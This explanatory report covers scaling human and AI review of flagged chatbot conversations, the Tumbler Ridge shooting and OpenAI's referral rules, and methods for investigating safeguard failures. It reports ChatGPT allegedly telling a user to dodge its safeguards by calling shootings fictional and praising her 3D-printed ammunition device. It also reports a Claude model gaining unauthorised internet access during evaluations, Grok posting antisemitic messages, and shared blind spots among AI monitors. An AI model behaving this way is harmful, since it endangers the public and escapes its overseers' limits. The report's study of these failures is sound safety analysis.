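Facebook made the best-known attempt to solve this problem by hiring. In May 2017, after users had broadcast killings and suicides, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to its existing 4,500. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg Says Facebook Will Add 3,000 People to Review Content*, he also promised to make it easier for users to report problems, which would increase the number of reports to review. Fortune's *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017) reports that the company spread the hiring over a year. That pace is reasonable for a permanent expansion but far too slow for a backlog that grows by thousands a day.

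A commentary in Fortune (2017) expressed doubt that even 7,500 reviewers could cope with almost 2 billion users, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether they did. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers by the spring of 2023, according to figures that Lykouris and Weng cite, so the expansion lasted. But the size of the workforce is a poor measure of how many harmful videos it missed. The Christchurch live stream came after the hiring year had ended, though one failure doesn't prove that the hires were useless. A fair test would compare miss rates and response times before and after the hiring, allowing for changes in the number of reports.

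A company that needs reviewers within days has to use people it already has. It can borrow reviewers from less urgent work such as spam, call back former reviewers, and keep a reserve of trained employees who practise a few times a year. Agency staff can join later. Managers should check which languages the new reviewers read and how much slack the lending team has, since the Texas example shows how quickly a team with little slack falls behind.

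#### Training and hidden test cases

Borrowed reviewers need the written rule, examples of conversations just on either side of it, and practice on closed cases. A day or two of training may be enough for first-line reading if hard cases go to someone else. An exam on 20 dangerous conversations can't reliably identify weak reviewers, because with a pass mark of 80%, someone who catches 75% of dangerous conversations would pass about 41% of the time.

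Test cases hidden in the normal queue give a much better measure. Giving each of the 100 reviewers three known dangerous conversations a day produces 300 results, enough to estimate the team's hit rate to within about five percentage points. The tests also raise the share of conversations in the queue that are dangerous from 1.8% to nearly 7%, close to the old level.

That second effect may reduce misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. When the researchers mixed 50 displays with known targets into 250 real ones, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Several other remedies had failed in earlier research, including video recording the searchers and making them wait before answering. Airports similarly project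 fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags.

But the students improved mainly on targets that resembled the planted ones, so a company that plants only school-shooting threats shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting poisoners. Reducing misses can also increase false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes contests in which 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed one. When half of the test images did, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

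The company should tell reviewers when they miss a test case, but it doesn't need to confirm every correct dismissal. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep getting such confirmations learn that targets are rare.

#### Second readers and specialists

*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that misses of rare targets could be readily reduced. Judging by the title, an undo button might help reviewers who have become used to clicking "dismiss", and it would be easy to add.

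A second reviewer should read borderline conversations without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and the company should escalate if either reviewer is worried. If each reviewer recognises 75% of dangerous conversations and their mistakes are independent, this rule would catch about 94%, compared with about 56% if both had to agree.

A majority vote among reviewers can miss more cases than a single reviewer would. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells when one image in ten showed one. Taking the majority of seven answers raised the miss rate because the typical student was wrong. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no works better, since a company can correct for a group that habitually guesses too low. In the blood-cell contests, where a fifth of the test images were positive, majority votes missed 28% of the cancerous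 cells. Averaging probabilities and correcting them using the test images lowered the miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

These checks take time. If each reviewer gets three test cases a day, 100 reviewers clear 5,700 real flags a day instead of 6,000. Giving one flag in ten a second reader as well uses almost all the remaining spare capacity, so clearing the backlog takes nearly ten months instead of 30 days. The company would need about 116 reviewers to clear it in 30 days.

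Cases that remain unclear should go to specialists, such as the mental health and behavioral experts OpenAI uses for difficult cases. A surge of first-line reviewers can send this smaller group more cases than it can handle, and trained psychologists are harder to borrow than spam reviewers. If the reviewers pass on 5% of harmless flags along with the dangerous ones they recognise, the specialists' queue grows from 122 cases a day to about 318 at a hit rate of 75%. If each case takes half an hour and each specialist reads for six hours a day, the company needs about 26 specialists instead of ten.

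#### Limits on distressing material

Reviewers may spend their day reading about suicide, abuse and killing. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes common protections, including licensed counsellors, group therapy and screening applicants for suitability. Software can also group near-duplicates so that fewer people see the same image, and find the relevant part of a video so that nobody has to watch all of it. These descriptions of practice don't establish how much harm the measures prevent.

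*HateBuffer* (2025) proposes softening hate speech before moderators see it. That may work when the category of abuse is obvious, but it works less well for threats of violence, because reviewers judge intent partly from the exact wording. For threats, the company can blur images by default, cap the hours anyone spends on graphic material, let reviewers skip a case without giving a reason, and offer counselling to temporary staff after they leave.

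Each reviewer on a larger team also sees fewer dangerous conversations. The average falls from about four a day with the original twenty reviewers to less than one with a hundred. This is better for the reviewers' health, but it may also cause them to lose the habit of recognising danger.

#### Ending the surge

The extra reviewers should stay until the threshold has returned to normal and the backlog is cleared. Suppose twenty people work alone for the first week, eighty more join for the second, and the threshold goes back to 900 after 14 days, with 20,860 flags still waiting. The full team can clear them in a little over four days, because only 1,080 new ones now arrive each day. If the eighty leave on day 14, the remaining twenty will need almost six months. Contracts should therefore allow for at least an extra week.

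### AI models as first-line reviewers

A company could avoid much of this hiring by having a language model read the flags first. In one closely related area, such models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI models that played users, many of them at risk of suicide. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes an updated version of the test, reports agreement of at least 0.77 between experts and AI judges and 0.78 between AI judges.

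But those judges were rating whether the chatbot had behaved safely. A reviewer of flags has to decide whether the user is dangerous, often with less information, and almost none of the users in the queue are. The clinicians also gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. *HateBuffer* was more sceptical about content moderation, judging that language models still lacked accuracy and consistency, though models have improved a great deal since 2025.

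#### Shared blind spots

The greater worry is that the AI reviewer will make the same mistakes as the classifier. The classifier found only weak evidence in conversations just above the threshold, and another model may dismiss them for the same reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

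Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI checkers make the same mistake. If each wrongly dismisses a share *p* of dangerous conversations, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both dismiss is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose two AI reviewers each dismiss 20% of the 90 dangerous conversations that reach them daily. If their errors were independent, both would dismiss 3.6 a day. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one of their methods, both would dismiss 8.8. Choosing the second model from another family reduced the correlation to 0.26, which would lower the number to 7.3. Keeping the same family but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would lower it to 6.2. The small benefit of switching families matches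 their results for 15 models, where pairing different families barely reduced shared mistakes. They tested factual claims, so the correlations for dangerous conversations could be quite different.

Using another kind of AI system as a reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that they were wrong on the same cases. Passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

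AI reviewers may also respond to what they are told about how common errors are. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries written by another AI and looked up more figures when the researchers told it that errors were common. An instruction such as "most of these flags are false" could therefore make an AI reviewer less thorough, and engineers should test such wording before using it.

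#### Dividing the work

A cautious approach is to use AI to decide what people read first and let it close only the clearest cases. If the AI reviewer performs as well as the second classifier in the earlier example, it dismisses 4,003 flags a day, including three dangerous ones, and leaves 1,087 for people, which twenty reviewers can handle.

The company still has to find out whether the AI is dismissing dangerous conversations. Random checks are too weak for this, since people who reread 100 dismissed flags a day would expect to find one dangerous conversation about every two weeks. Planted test cases work better, as long as they include conversations that the classifier missed and the company learned of from users, families or the police. Only those can show whether the AI misses the same kinds of conversations as the classifier.

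## The Tumbler Ridge case and the bar for telling the police

OpenAI's software flagged the shooter about eight months before the attack at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff read the shooter's conversations, and the company decided not to call the police. A tighter classifier threshold or a larger review team would not have fixed this failure.

### From the flag to the shooting

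In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. People then checked whether the account broke the usage policy and considered whether to refer it to the police, as the company's vice president of global policy confirmed in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The company banned the account but made no referral because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

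The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gives more detail, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some read the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police contact can cause.

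Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI did not know this. The police did not have access to her ChatGPT conversations.

After the ban, she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary conceded that the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two family members at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the shooting.

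### Allegations that OpenAI has not confirmed

Victims' families, survivors and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI, and their claims about June 2025 go further than the company's account. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two of the employees who read the conversations thought Van Rootselaar was likely to hurt someone badly and advised the company to alert Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The province's lawsuit therefore does not independently confirm the Journal's story, and the Journal's February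 article mentions leaders without naming Altman. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true.

Other allegations concern the chatbot's answers. Mother Jones, a US magazine, reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In November, citing several unnamed sources, the magazine reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later told her how to improve it.

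The public may soon be able to check some of this. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a federal judge in California, Corley, refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and ordered their release on December 8. The order leaves out conversations about weapons and explosives, so the November claim will be the hardest to check. The ruling describes the withheld conversations as involving "tactical advice and operational guidance". This suggests that the model gave help it should have refused, although the wording may come from the plaintiffs, who asked for those passages to stay sealed.

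### Which safeguard failed

The failure in June 2025 occurred at referral, the last of OpenAI's safeguards. It is less clear whether the fault lay in the written rule or in the decision leaders made under it. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company would refer the same account under its newer criteria, which suggests the rule was at fault. The Journal's account suggests the fault was at least partly one of judgement. If several employees read the file and wanted to call the police, they presumably thought the rule allowed it.

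A new rule is enough if any careful reader would have closed the case under the old one. If leaders overruled people who had read the old rule correctly, OpenAI also needs to change who can make or block a referral, for example by letting two trained reviewers refer a case on their own authority. OpenAI could test whether careful readers would have closed the case by giving the file and the old rule to reviewers who don't know the outcome. It would have to disguise the case carefully, because most people in the field now know about Tumbler Ridge.

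A banned user came back unnoticed, which was certainly a second failure. If the reports about the chatbot's answers are right, the model also failed.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. This would not have changed the June decision, because the system had already flagged the account. It could matter for the second account, where O'Leary did not say in her letter whether software flagged any of the conversations. If they were violent and went unflagged, the classifier failed too.

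### The old criterion and the new one

A company that lowers its bar for referral will report users to the police on weaker evidence, which for a classifier is called tightening the threshold. OpenAI has published only outlines of its rules. The table compares the rule it applied in June 2025 with the one it described in February and April 2026.

| | June 2025 | February and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
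| Basic standard | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Stated target, means and timing | Apparently expected | Not required |
| Hard cases | Staff debated, and leaders reportedly decided | Mental health and behavioral experts help to assess them |
| Van Rootselaar's first account | Ban, no referral | Referral, according to O'Leary |

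The new rule fits how people write to chatbots. Someone planning an attack has no reason to give a chatbot the address and date, so a reviewer who waits for all three details will mostly catch people who are boasting or careless.

Both versions still require the danger to be imminent. The shooting took place about eight months after the ban, so unless Van Rootselaar had planned an earlier attack and put it off, the danger in June 2025 was not imminent in the ordinary sense. Someone applying the new rule strictly could again decide not to refer the account to police. OpenAI says it would now refer the account, which implies that it reads "imminent" more loosely than before. O'Leary promised to keep analysing how the company assesses imminence, but she did not define the word in her letter.

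A company could avoid the problem by having two standards. It would call emergency services about an imminent threat, and refer a credible threat that isn't imminent to a police unit or threat-assessment team that can check for earlier incidents and access to guns before anyone visits the person. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a referral would have let someone read the chats alongside the record of police visits and gun removals.

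O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which may mean before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by early February, the company could have found this account by rereading the cases it had closed under the old ones. Even if it had reread only a few, it would probably have included this one, since few banned accounts can have caused a debate among a dozen employees.

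### What the Canadian government asked for

Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa in late February. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) reports that Solomon was disappointed that he heard of no "substantial new safety protocols", and that Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened regulation if the company didn't change its practices. O'Leary's letter followed on February 26. Besides the referral rule and the threshold reviews, she promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators and referrals to local helplines for users in distress.

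David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the commitments "cold comfort" and asked for a national standard with a minimum reporting threshold, according to Global News. Solomon complained that the letter contained no detailed plan, and wanted to know how people make review decisions and apply escalation thresholds.

On March 4, Solomon met Altman and asked OpenAI to apply its new standards to cases it had flagged in the past, and to report to the RCMP any that now qualified. Of the government's requests, this was the most likely to identify another dangerous person. Solomon said Altman had confirmed the review was under way. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that, when asked for comment, a company spokesperson described OpenAI's other changes but didn't specifically confirm the review.

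Altman apologised to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about two a day worldwide, or about one for every four million weekly users if ChatGPT still had the 800 million it had a year earlier.

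OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new rule raised the number of referrals. Even if the number did rise, the cause could be the rule, better detection, more users or more violence. Without outcomes, outsiders also can't tell how many referrals identified real threats and how many were false alarms that frightened families.

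OpenAI publishes more detail about other contacts with the authorities. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page separates 620 government requests for data other than message content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. It also counts 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. Publishing a few similar figures about violence would make the referral count much more useful:

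| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Referrals in earlier quarters, with the number of users | Whether the new rule changed the rate |
| Users whom investigators examined but did not refer | How selective the rule is |
| What the police found in each case | How many referrals were needless |
| Attacks by people whom OpenAI had flagged but not referred | How many dangerous users the rule still misses |
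| Referrals that came from reopened cases | What the review of earlier flags achieved |

The fourth figure is the most important one after a company misses a case that leads to severe harm. It is also the hardest to collect, because the company doesn't learn of every attack. The company could start with users who are the subject of emergency police requests and check whether its staff had seen their accounts before.

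OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. Rijo found no commitment to publish referrals by country or numbers of bans.

#### The limits announced on the same day

The October announcement also changed what ChatGPT will discuss. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model will give less detail about past mass attacks and attackers, even if the information is available elsewhere. It will refuse to reconstruct an attack, to describe the attacker's weapons or where they came from, or to compare the harm of different attacks in detail. Users can still ask how attacks affected communities and how to recognise warning signs. The model will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing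 in their chats suggests violent intent.

The limits on details of past attacks apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so claiming to write fiction should no longer get around them. They are a sensible response to the kind of evasion Mother Jones described, but they also keep those details from historians and journalists. The stricter weapons rule for teenagers depends on OpenAI's estimate of a user's age. It might have applied to Van Rootselaar, since according to Corley's ruling the user in these cases had identified herself as a minor.

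ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Like a ban, a pause stops the model from helping but doesn't warn anybody outside the company. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. This alert is a useful step between a ban and a call to the police, provided that it is safe to tell the parents.

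### What a lower bar costs

A referral gives the police a person's private thoughts and may send armed officers to their home. Many people who write about violence are no danger to anyone. Some are novelists, and others have obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can cause unwanted violent thoughts that horrify them. An officer who arrives expecting an attacker may find someone in a mental-health crisis, and the visit can turn violent.

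The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Imagine that investigators at the invented company from the earlier examples examine 1,000 users a quarter, of whom 20 will go on to attack someone:

| | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users referred | 50 | 200 |
| Future attackers among them | 8 | 12 |
| Needless referrals | 42 | 188 |

Under the flexible rule, the company identifies four more attackers but makes 146 more needless referrals, about 37 for each additional attacker. If the police can stop only half of the attackers they hear about, the company makes 73 more needless referrals for each additional attack they prevent. Many people would accept that ratio to prevent a school shooting, but fewer would accept it to prevent a fistfight, so the bar should depend on the severity of the possible harm as well as its probability.

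People may also stop confiding in the chatbot. If a third of the future attackers learn about the flexible rule and keep their plans to themselves, the chatbot identifies only eight attackers, the same number as under the strict rule before, and the needless referrals achieve nothing. Harmless users may stop confiding too, which would be a particular loss for those who are frightened by their own thoughts and whom the chatbot might have persuaded to see a doctor.

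Two violence referrals a day, spread over many countries, add little to police workload. The child-safety reports arrive at about 700 a day. If violence referrals approached that number, a serious warning could wait behind hundreds of vague ones, the same problem that reviewers have with too many flags. Threats are also harder to assess than images, because an officer has to predict what somebody will do.

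#### The man in Espírito Santo

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots by linking to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, according to Rijo, came from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, and was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to the authorities, he had spent two months telling the chatbot how he meant to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities released the man on August 13, after 54 days in custody, on condition that he wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son.

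His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have prevented a murder or led to the jailing of a man who never meant to act on his words, and it is odd to cite the case as a success before a court has decided which. If the dates are right, he was in custody by about June 20, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter in which it counted more than 200 referrals.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the objection is serious, because the same message can be a plan or a line in a story, depending on what the chatbot had just asked. A prosecutor who sees only one side of the conversation can't tell which it is. A company that makes a referral should send enough of both sides for the police to understand the exchange.

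### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

Families of the victims filed the first seven lawsuits in California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that school staff and students added 30 in September. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, accusing it of walking away from mediation. British Columbia sued on September 21, seeking damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. By November there were 41 suits.

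OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records were there and the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. They added that some families might recover little more than funeral costs under the province's wrongful-death rules.

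On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all the suits, arguing that neither had a duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had argued in October that they did. He relied on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, the 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court established that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT had played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither ChatGPT nor the defendants are licensed psychotherapists under California law.

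The comparison with therapists is stronger than OpenAI's answer suggests. A therapist's duty comes partly from the licence, but also from the fact that the therapist may be the only person who knows about a threat, and the intended victim has no way to find out. A company whose staff have read a threatening conversation can be in the same position. But a reviewer has only a transcript and limited information about who wrote it, while a therapist has met the patient, usually many times, and can ask more questions.

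Even a therapist's duty might not have covered this case. In California, that duty applies to a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the public does not yet know whether Van Rootselaar identified one in June 2025. OpenAI's rule no longer requires a stated target, so it is broader than the legal standard for therapists. But the rule is voluntary, so the company can change it at any time and nobody can enforce it.

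OpenAI also argues that the US First Amendment covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. The argument seems to apply better to the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than to the claim that employees should have called the police. Even if a company is free to publish violent material, that doesn't settle what its staff should do after reading a threat.

The best argument against a broad legal duty to report is that it would encourage needless referrals. If a company has to pay damages for every attack it failed to report but nothing for needless referrals, its lawyers will advise it to report almost everyone. Geist argues for more transparency instead of more reporting to the police. Transparency would let the public judge companies' thresholds for reporting, but it wouldn't by itself have led anyone to visit Van Rootselaar.

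Eby's proposal for a national minimum could avoid some of these problems if legislators drafted it narrowly. It could require companies to tell the police when trained reviewers find a credible threat to kill or seriously injure people, whether or not the user has named a date. It could also protect companies from liability for careful decisions to report or not to report. A common rule would also help with users who move to another company's chatbot after a ban.

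Even if OpenAI had a legal duty to warn the police, it is unclear what they could have done at Tumbler Ridge. They already knew about the shooter's mental-health problems and had once taken guns from the home, so a warning might have told them little new. It might equally have given them information they needed, since a description of gun violence means more to an officer who knows that the writer has had access to guns. The plaintiffs will probably have to persuade a court that a call in June 2025 would have made a difference the following February.

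## Finding out why the safeguard failed

After a safeguard fails, investigators have to work out which earlier change would have prevented the harm. When people made a decision only once, such as not calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, investigators may never be sure whether a different choice would have prevented it. Software is easier to investigate because engineers can rerun the same case with one part changed.

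In our hypothetical case, a patient nearly died after following a chatbot's advice on a drug dose. He had mentioned his kidney disease early in a long conversation and asked about the dose 27 messages later. The chatbot recommended the usual adult dose, which is too much for someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly.

### Replaying the conversation

Investigators begin with a timeline that includes changes to the system as well as the conversation itself:

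- March 2: Engineers add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to repeat warnings.
- March 9: The company releases a new version of the model.
- March 11, 8:10 p.m.: The patient mentions his kidney disease.
- March 11, 9:02 p.m.: The model recommends the dose. The classifier reads only one message at a time and scores the answer 310, far below its threshold of 900.
- March 14: The doctor's email arrives.

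Engineers first suspect the March 9 update because it came two days before the harm. To test this, they load the model version, system prompt, settings and classifier that the response team saved, then enter the patient's conversation up to the question about the dose.

Investigators have to repeat their tests many times because the model's answers vary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. A Claude model acted outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

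Suppose the dangerous dose appears in 60 of 500 reruns. Engineers then change one layer at a time and run the conversation another 500 times after each change.

| What engineers change | Dangerous answers that reach the user, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Restore the model version from before March 9 | 55 |
| Remove the March 2 line from the system prompt | 12 |
| Let the classifier read the whole conversation | 9 |
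| Remove the line and let the classifier read the whole conversation | 2 |

The update was probably not to blame, since the difference between 60 and 55 could easily be due to chance. Removing the line about warnings prevents 80% of the dangerous answers, and the better classifier prevents 85%. Either change would probably have protected the patient.

Changing one layer at a time can mislead engineers in two ways. If two changes are harmful only in combination, undoing either one solves the problem, and engineers may blame whichever they tested first. If each of two faults is enough to cause the harm, undoing only one makes no difference, so neither appears to be a cause. Testing every combination solves both problems. Four suspected causes give 16 combinations, which is few enough to test for a single conversation.

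Even if the repaired system gives no dangerous answer in 500 reruns, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. If 10,000 users a month ask a similar question, up to 60 of them could get a dangerous answer.

### Searching for the same failure elsewhere

The next step is an extent-of-condition review, a search of past and present cases for the same failure. In the drug case, staff search all conversations since March 2 in which a user mentioned kidney disease and later asked about a dose. If they find 2,400 and the failure rate was the same 12%, about 290 users received dangerous advice. The company should warn them quickly, because some may still be taking the drug. Staff should then widen the search to conversations that mention pregnancy or liver disease, and to any other product with the same line in its prompt.

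Anthropic had to widen a search of this kind in 2026, after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August while preparing material for outside investigators.

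It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Three of them had also turned up in an earlier AI search, so those three may be easy to find. Planted test cases, like those hidden in reviewers' queues, would be a better check.

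### Five whys, fault trees and CAST

A replay shows which parts of the software mattered, but not why the company built or changed them that way. Investigators in other industries have several methods for finding that out.

The simplest method is the five whys, which Toyota made famous. The investigator asks why the harm happened, then asks why about each answer, usually about five times. The patient took a dangerous dose because the chatbot recommended it. The chatbot recommended that dose because it left out a warning about kidney disease. It left out the warning because of a new line in the prompt. Engineers added the line because users had complained about repeated warnings, and they missed the danger because their tests contained only short conversations.

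This takes an hour and leads to longer test conversations, a useful repair. But it follows a single path, so two teams can investigate the same accident honestly and reach different causes. If someone had begun by asking why the classifier let the answer through, they would have arrived at a decision to save computing costs by scoring messages separately. Alan Card's *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017) makes this objection about hospitals.

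A fault tree shows several paths to a harm at once. The harm is at the top, and the events that led to it are below. Events that had to occur together are joined by AND, and events that were each sufficient alone are joined by OR. For the patient to see the dangerous dose, the model had to recommend it AND the classifier had to let it through. The model recommends it 12% of the time, and the classifier that reads whole conversations lets through 15% of those answers, so the patient sees it in 0.12 × 0.15 = 1.8% of cases, or 9 in 500.

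The multiplication works here because the 15% comes from reruns of this conversation. If engineers had taken that figure from tests on short conversations, the product could be far too low, since the model and the classifier may both fail to use a fact from 27 messages earlier. A fault tree also can't easily represent a factor such as pressure to reduce complaints, which makes several errors more likely but isn't necessary for any of them.

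Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for accidents in which every part may have worked as designed. Investigators draw a diagram of everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the system safe, with the instructions each gave and the information each received. They ask what each should have prevented, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.

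In the drug case, CAST might show that medical advisers had to approve new model versions but not changes to the prompt. It might also show that the team that wrote the prompt had a target for reducing complaints and did not know that the classifier read messages one at a time. Everyone would have done their own job without anyone being responsible for the risk in long conversations. Extending medical review to prompt changes would also prevent failures unrelated to kidneys.

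CAST requires interviews and often takes weeks. It gives no probabilities and can produce a long, unranked list of improvements. A company might use the five whys for minor incidents and reserve CAST for level 4 and above. It would run a replay in both cases.

### Whether there is a single root cause

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious accidents need several faults at once, none sufficient alone. If so, the "root cause" is where the investigators stopped. In the drug case, they could stop at the line in the prompt, the classifier, the rule about medical review or the target for complaints. People also have reasons to prefer one stopping place to another. The company's lawyers may want the investigation to stop at a software bug, while the patient's lawyers may want it to stop at a manager's decision.

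This is a good argument against naming only one cause, but investigators have to stop somewhere to give engineers something to repair, and some stopping places are better than others. They can continue until they find something the company can change to prevent other failures too, and list every contributing factor they find along the way. For the software, the replay also shows which factors mattered most.

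#### Grok's posts of July 2025

xAI's explanation of an incident in July 2025 shows both the value of experiments and the problem of where to stop. Its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In a statement on July 12, xAI traced this to a change in the code that prepares Grok's instructions. The change had brought back old instructions, and they stayed active for about 16 hours before the company switched the bot off.

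Engineers removed and tested individual instructions to find the harmful ones, a technique called ablation. They identified three, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to write engaging, humanlike replies. According to xAI, these instructions led the bot to copy extremist views from the posts around it. The company deleted the old code.

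This finding is plausible and unusually specific. But xAI also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, which is harder to accept. An instruction to match someone's tone shouldn't be enough to make a well-trained model praise Hitler. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions and posts to several models. If others had refused, that would have shown that the model's training also contributed. xAI also didn't explain in its statement why no test had caught the behavior before the change went live.

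### Why good investigations can lead to weak repairs

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis for decades, and researchers who study the results often sort the recommendations by strength. Strong ones change the equipment or the process to make the error difficult or impossible, for example by using a connector that fits only the correct tube. Medium ones include checklists and extra staff. Weak ones, such as training, reminders and new written policies, depend on people remembering to act differently.

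*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) examined 227 analyses of serious events in Victoria, Australia. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8% were rated strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. About 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from an American teaching hospital. The most common proposals were training (20%), process changes (about 20%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15%). Several types of event kept recurring.

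These studies don't prove that the weak recommendations caused the repeated events. The ratings rest largely on general knowledge of human error, and serious events are too rare in one hospital to show whether a particular repair worked. Still, a training course does not repair a flaw in a system's design. Training appeals to investigators because it is cheap, quick and within their authority.

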